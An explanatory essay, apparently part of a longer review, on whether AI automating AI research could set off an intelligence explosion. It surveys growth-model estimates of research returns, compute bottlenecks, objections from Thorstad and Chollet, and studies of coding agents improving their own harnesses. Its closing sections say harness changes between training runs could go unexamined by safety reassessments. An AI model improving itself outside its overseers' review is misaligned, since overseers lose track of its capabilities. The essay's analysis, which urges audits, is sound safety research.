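In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a question that evidence could settle. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind's thinking ability grows when it uses that ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side in disputes like his with Hanson write down the curve of returns it expects and state which explanations it thinks history has already ruled out.

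### A growth model for software

Most later attempts use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let $L$ be the research effort. Progress is then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi}L^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes crowding. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how existing software affects the search for better software. Good tools raise it, and using up the easy ideas lowers it. If $\varphi$ is below 1, a research team of constant size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

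Now suppose AI does the research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c'A^{s}, \qquad s = \varphi + \lambda.$$

The time that software needs to double from level $A$ is

$$T(A) = \int_A^{2A} \frac{dx}{c'x^{s}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T(2A) = 2^{1-s}\,T(A).$$

Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-s}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the total time for several doublings if the first one takes a year.

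| $\varphi + \lambda$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In every row, AI improves AI, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so the model must break down at some point. At 0.8, progress continues indefinitely but keeps slowing.

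### How researchers estimate the exponents

Nobody can observe $\varphi$ and $\lambda$ directly, so researchers usually estimate a ratio instead:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

As long as $\varphi$ is below 1, $r$ is above 1 exactly when $\varphi + \lambda$ is above 1. The ratio $r$ is useful because it can be calculated from two growth rates. In the model, software can improve at a steady percentage rate only if growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work. In that case, $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, $r$ is 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, then $\varphi$ is also 0.6, and the exponent in the table, $\varphi + \lambda$, is 1.2, which differs from $r$.

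The best data come from chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, examines the open-source chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's developers record how much each accepted change improves its play and how many tests they run on proposed changes. The paper converts the improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and estimates $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but too close to rule out a value above it. The paper's central estimates for four other kinds of software are all above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate. Its estimate for the whole US economy is about 0.25.

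In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models and used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimate was well above 1. But they warned that the count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the "residual connections" in language models were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

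Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted an earlier estimate to fit a future in which AI does all AI research. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made five changes:

| Reason for the change | $r$ afterwards |
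|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training add to this | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, which make new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the result. The first change alone determines whether the central estimate is above or below 1. It multiplies $r$ by 2, a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the same steps would give a central estimate of about 1.0.

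Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of this speed comes from an initial jump in research capacity rather than from compounding. Their scenario begins when a company replaces every researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which they expect to make software progress about 8 times as fast immediately. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, that jump alone would produce four years of ordinary progress in a year, even if each later doubling took as long as the last. They also assume that $r$ keeps falling as software approaches its limits. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, progress begins to slow after software has improved about 50-fold.

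### When experiments need computing power

The step from $L$ to $A$ in the model assumes that research consists only of thinking. Research also requires testing ideas on chips, and better software does not supply more chips. In Davidson and Houlden's model, AI increases the amount of thinking 900-fold at the start of the scenario, but software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because the supply of chips for experiments stays the same and many of the AI researchers work in parallel.

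Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input at a leading company, and labour for the rest. If the two combine in the simplest standard way, holding computing power fixed cuts $r$ to a third, which puts all their central estimates below 1. If $\varphi$ and $\lambda$ are again both 0.6, the exponent falls from $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ to $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, which moves the software from the top row of the growth table to the bottom one.

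The size of the effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and the exponent remains $\varphi + \lambda$ in the long run. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra thinking eventually has almost no effect, the exponent approaches $\varphi$ alone, and an explosion requires $\varphi$ to be above 1. They consider a $\varphi$ that high implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

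Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, which measures how easily computing and staff can replace each other. They used data on how four AI companies divided their resources between chips and staff from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought much more computing per employee, which suggested that one could replace the other well ($\sigma = 2.58$). But models also grew, so a test at nearly full size needed far more computing. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by how many such tests it could run, the estimate fell to about zero, which suggested that neither could replace the other.

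The two results imply opposite answers about an explosion, and the data, with only 27 observations, can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for computing used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used in training. That assumption keeps the number of nearly full-size tests constant, which weakens the second result most.

Computing power doesn't have to stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment that companies can spend on more chips to develop even better models. This loop could speed up progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, but only as fast as manufacturers could supply the chips.

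### Better researchers or just more of them

In all these models, better software has the same effect as adding researchers of equal ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency (how much AI research a given number of chips can do) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all).

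An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, an enormous amount of AI labour sits idle until people do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with no additional labour, so the existing chips have to be shared among more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86). The table compares this with earlier estimates of $r$, though the estimates use different measures of software and calculate their ranges differently.

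| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software around 2030 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. If people still had to do 20% of the research, the next doubling would reduce that share to 8%. After allowing for the part of the trend that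 comes from larger training runs, Tadepalli puts capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which question to study, but people still mostly make that kind of decision themselves. Capability may therefore be a tighter limit than the figure of 3.45 suggests.

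Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments and training. Its most useful result is that better data on efficiency would remove more of the uncertainty than better data on all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ by a factor of ten.

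### How strong the loop is today

These estimates mostly apply to a future in which AI does most or all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the present loop, which still includes people, could sustain an acceleration by itself. They assumed that $r$ is 1, in which case it can do so only if each doubling of software efficiency at least doubles research effort.

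Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for research productivity to double as well. Based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50%.

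By this calculation, AI speeds up AI research, but the speedup would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, since the company's staff and computing power were growing too. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure has been rising. The conclusion depends heavily on $r$, and with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, even 9% would be slightly more than enough to keep the speedup from fading.

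An acceleration could also begin and then stop. If AI is good at improving only some parts of training, the other parts will eventually limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most with work that a program can check easily.

### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an extraordinary claim about growth, and that its defenders have not provided strong enough evidence for that claim. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

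However, the fact that ideas get harder to find is not enough to prevent an acceleration. Over those four decades, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, which gives an $r$ of about 5, one of the highest in any field. Chips could not design and manufacture their own successors, so they did not set off an explosion. This relates to another of Thorstad's reasons, that a process with many parts can advance only as fast as its slowest part.

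Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In games such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in playing strength. Modern AI shows a similar pattern, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding roughly 15 points to Epoch AI's index. But whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much research each extra point makes possible, which chess ratings don't measure. If each point added 15% to research productivity, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, a steady rise in points would be enough.

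Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Most of the ranges in the table of estimates include 1, and allowing for experiments can push the central values below 1. This evidence leaves an explosion possible but does not establish that one is likely.

François Chollet, a software engineer who later devised the ARC puzzles, gave a different argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves itself recursively, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. The people and resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, but he judged that physics advanced no faster from 1950 to 2000 than in the fifty years before. He thought that whenever one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

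This is good evidence against the view that feedback always produces an explosion. But better instruments did not increase the number of scientists in proportion to their discoveries, the way better software would increase the number of automated researchers. In the growth model, instruments affect only $\varphi$, while automated research also adds $\lambda$. Chollet's measure also depends on judgment, because there is no unit for progress in physics.

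Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He thought every mind is specialised for its own problems and depends on its body and culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little. One language model can now do a wide range of work, which is evidence against the strong form of this claim. A weaker form is still plausible, because AI could become extremely good at improving training code while advancing more slowly in work that depends on long experience of the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues show that this kind of self-improvement loop could accelerate without the economy accelerating as much.

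### Why experiments level off

Systems that improve their own harnesses often make their largest gains early, as ELITE did. Because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, it would level off even if returns stayed high, so this pattern alone doesn't show that returns are diminishing.

Suppose an agent halves its failures in every round. Its score might go from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so its gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5 although it makes the same proportional improvement each time. In general, if $V_0$ is the starting score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\eta_t$ is the gain in round $t$, then

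$$\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \eta_3 + \dots \le 1 - V_0.$$

If every round brings a gain, the gains must shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) start from this inequality in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a study of coding agents at the software company OnCorps.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku had four rounds to repair each of 55 software faults. The harness stayed the same, so the agents could revise their repairs but not themselves. On a scale where 1 means all the tests pass, Sonnet's average score rose by 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth, and Haiku's gains also shrank.

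Part of this decline comes from the experiment's design. Each run stopped once a repair passed, and the solved task then counted as a gain of zero in every later round. The tasks still unsolved were also the harder ones. The average gain could therefore be smaller in round 4 than in round 2 even if the agent was just as good at revising its work.

A faulty test can also produce a false ceiling. Before the main experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scoring program on 50 repairs they knew to be correct, and it rejected 23. Without this check, agents would have appeared to get stuck at little more than half the tasks, however good they were.

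They also looked at 401 sessions of real work in which programmers used AI. The amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next, but it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed. People tend to make large changes first and polish afterwards, so this pattern is not evidence of a limit specific to AI.

### Can a new harness extend what a fixed model can do?

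One possible cause of levelling off is that the model has reached its limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a fixed model has a maximum performance that no harness can exceed, but that a better harness may bring more of this potential within reach. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test separately and save it for later rounds. It could then check repairs it couldn't check before, without any change to its weights. If this happens often, gains could hold steady or even grow for a while before the model reaches its limit.

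They therefore want safety assessors to check for changes to the harness as well as the model. Companies currently schedule many reassessments around training, so a major change to a harness between training runs might go unexamined.

The argument's algebra is simple and has been verified by computer, but the argument assumes that harness changes can extend what an agent can do and that the model sets a final limit. The experiments by Kim and colleagues weakly support the first assumption, because a new harness solved slightly more legal questions than the original even when both had many attempts. The second assumption is plausible, but nobody knows how high the limit is. It could be far above what today's agents achieve, because a harness can contain any program the model can write.

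Running more agents extends a fixed model's reach less if they all make the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 sets of attempts at the 55 repairs, from two Claude models with different instructions. On at least one task, all 30 attempts failed. On 23 tasks, most of the attempts failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Agents from different companies might have made more varied mistakes. Still, the result supports Tadepalli's objection that more researchers of the same kind can't always replace a better one.

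Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that could separate the effect of the harness from the other causes. Researchers would give one fixed model four harnesses in turn. The first would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search the code, and the fourth could write new tools and keep them. Every agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after it succeeded. Researchers would record the gain in each round and how many tasks each agent could solve at least once in many attempts.

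If the model solved tasks with a richer harness that it never solved with the simpler ones, the harness changes would have expanded what it can do. If it solved the same tasks with all four, these particular changes would have made the agent only faster or more reliable. To find out whether the new tools also help an agent make further improvements, researchers would also need to compare agents from early and late rounds, using a test like Weco's ignition test.
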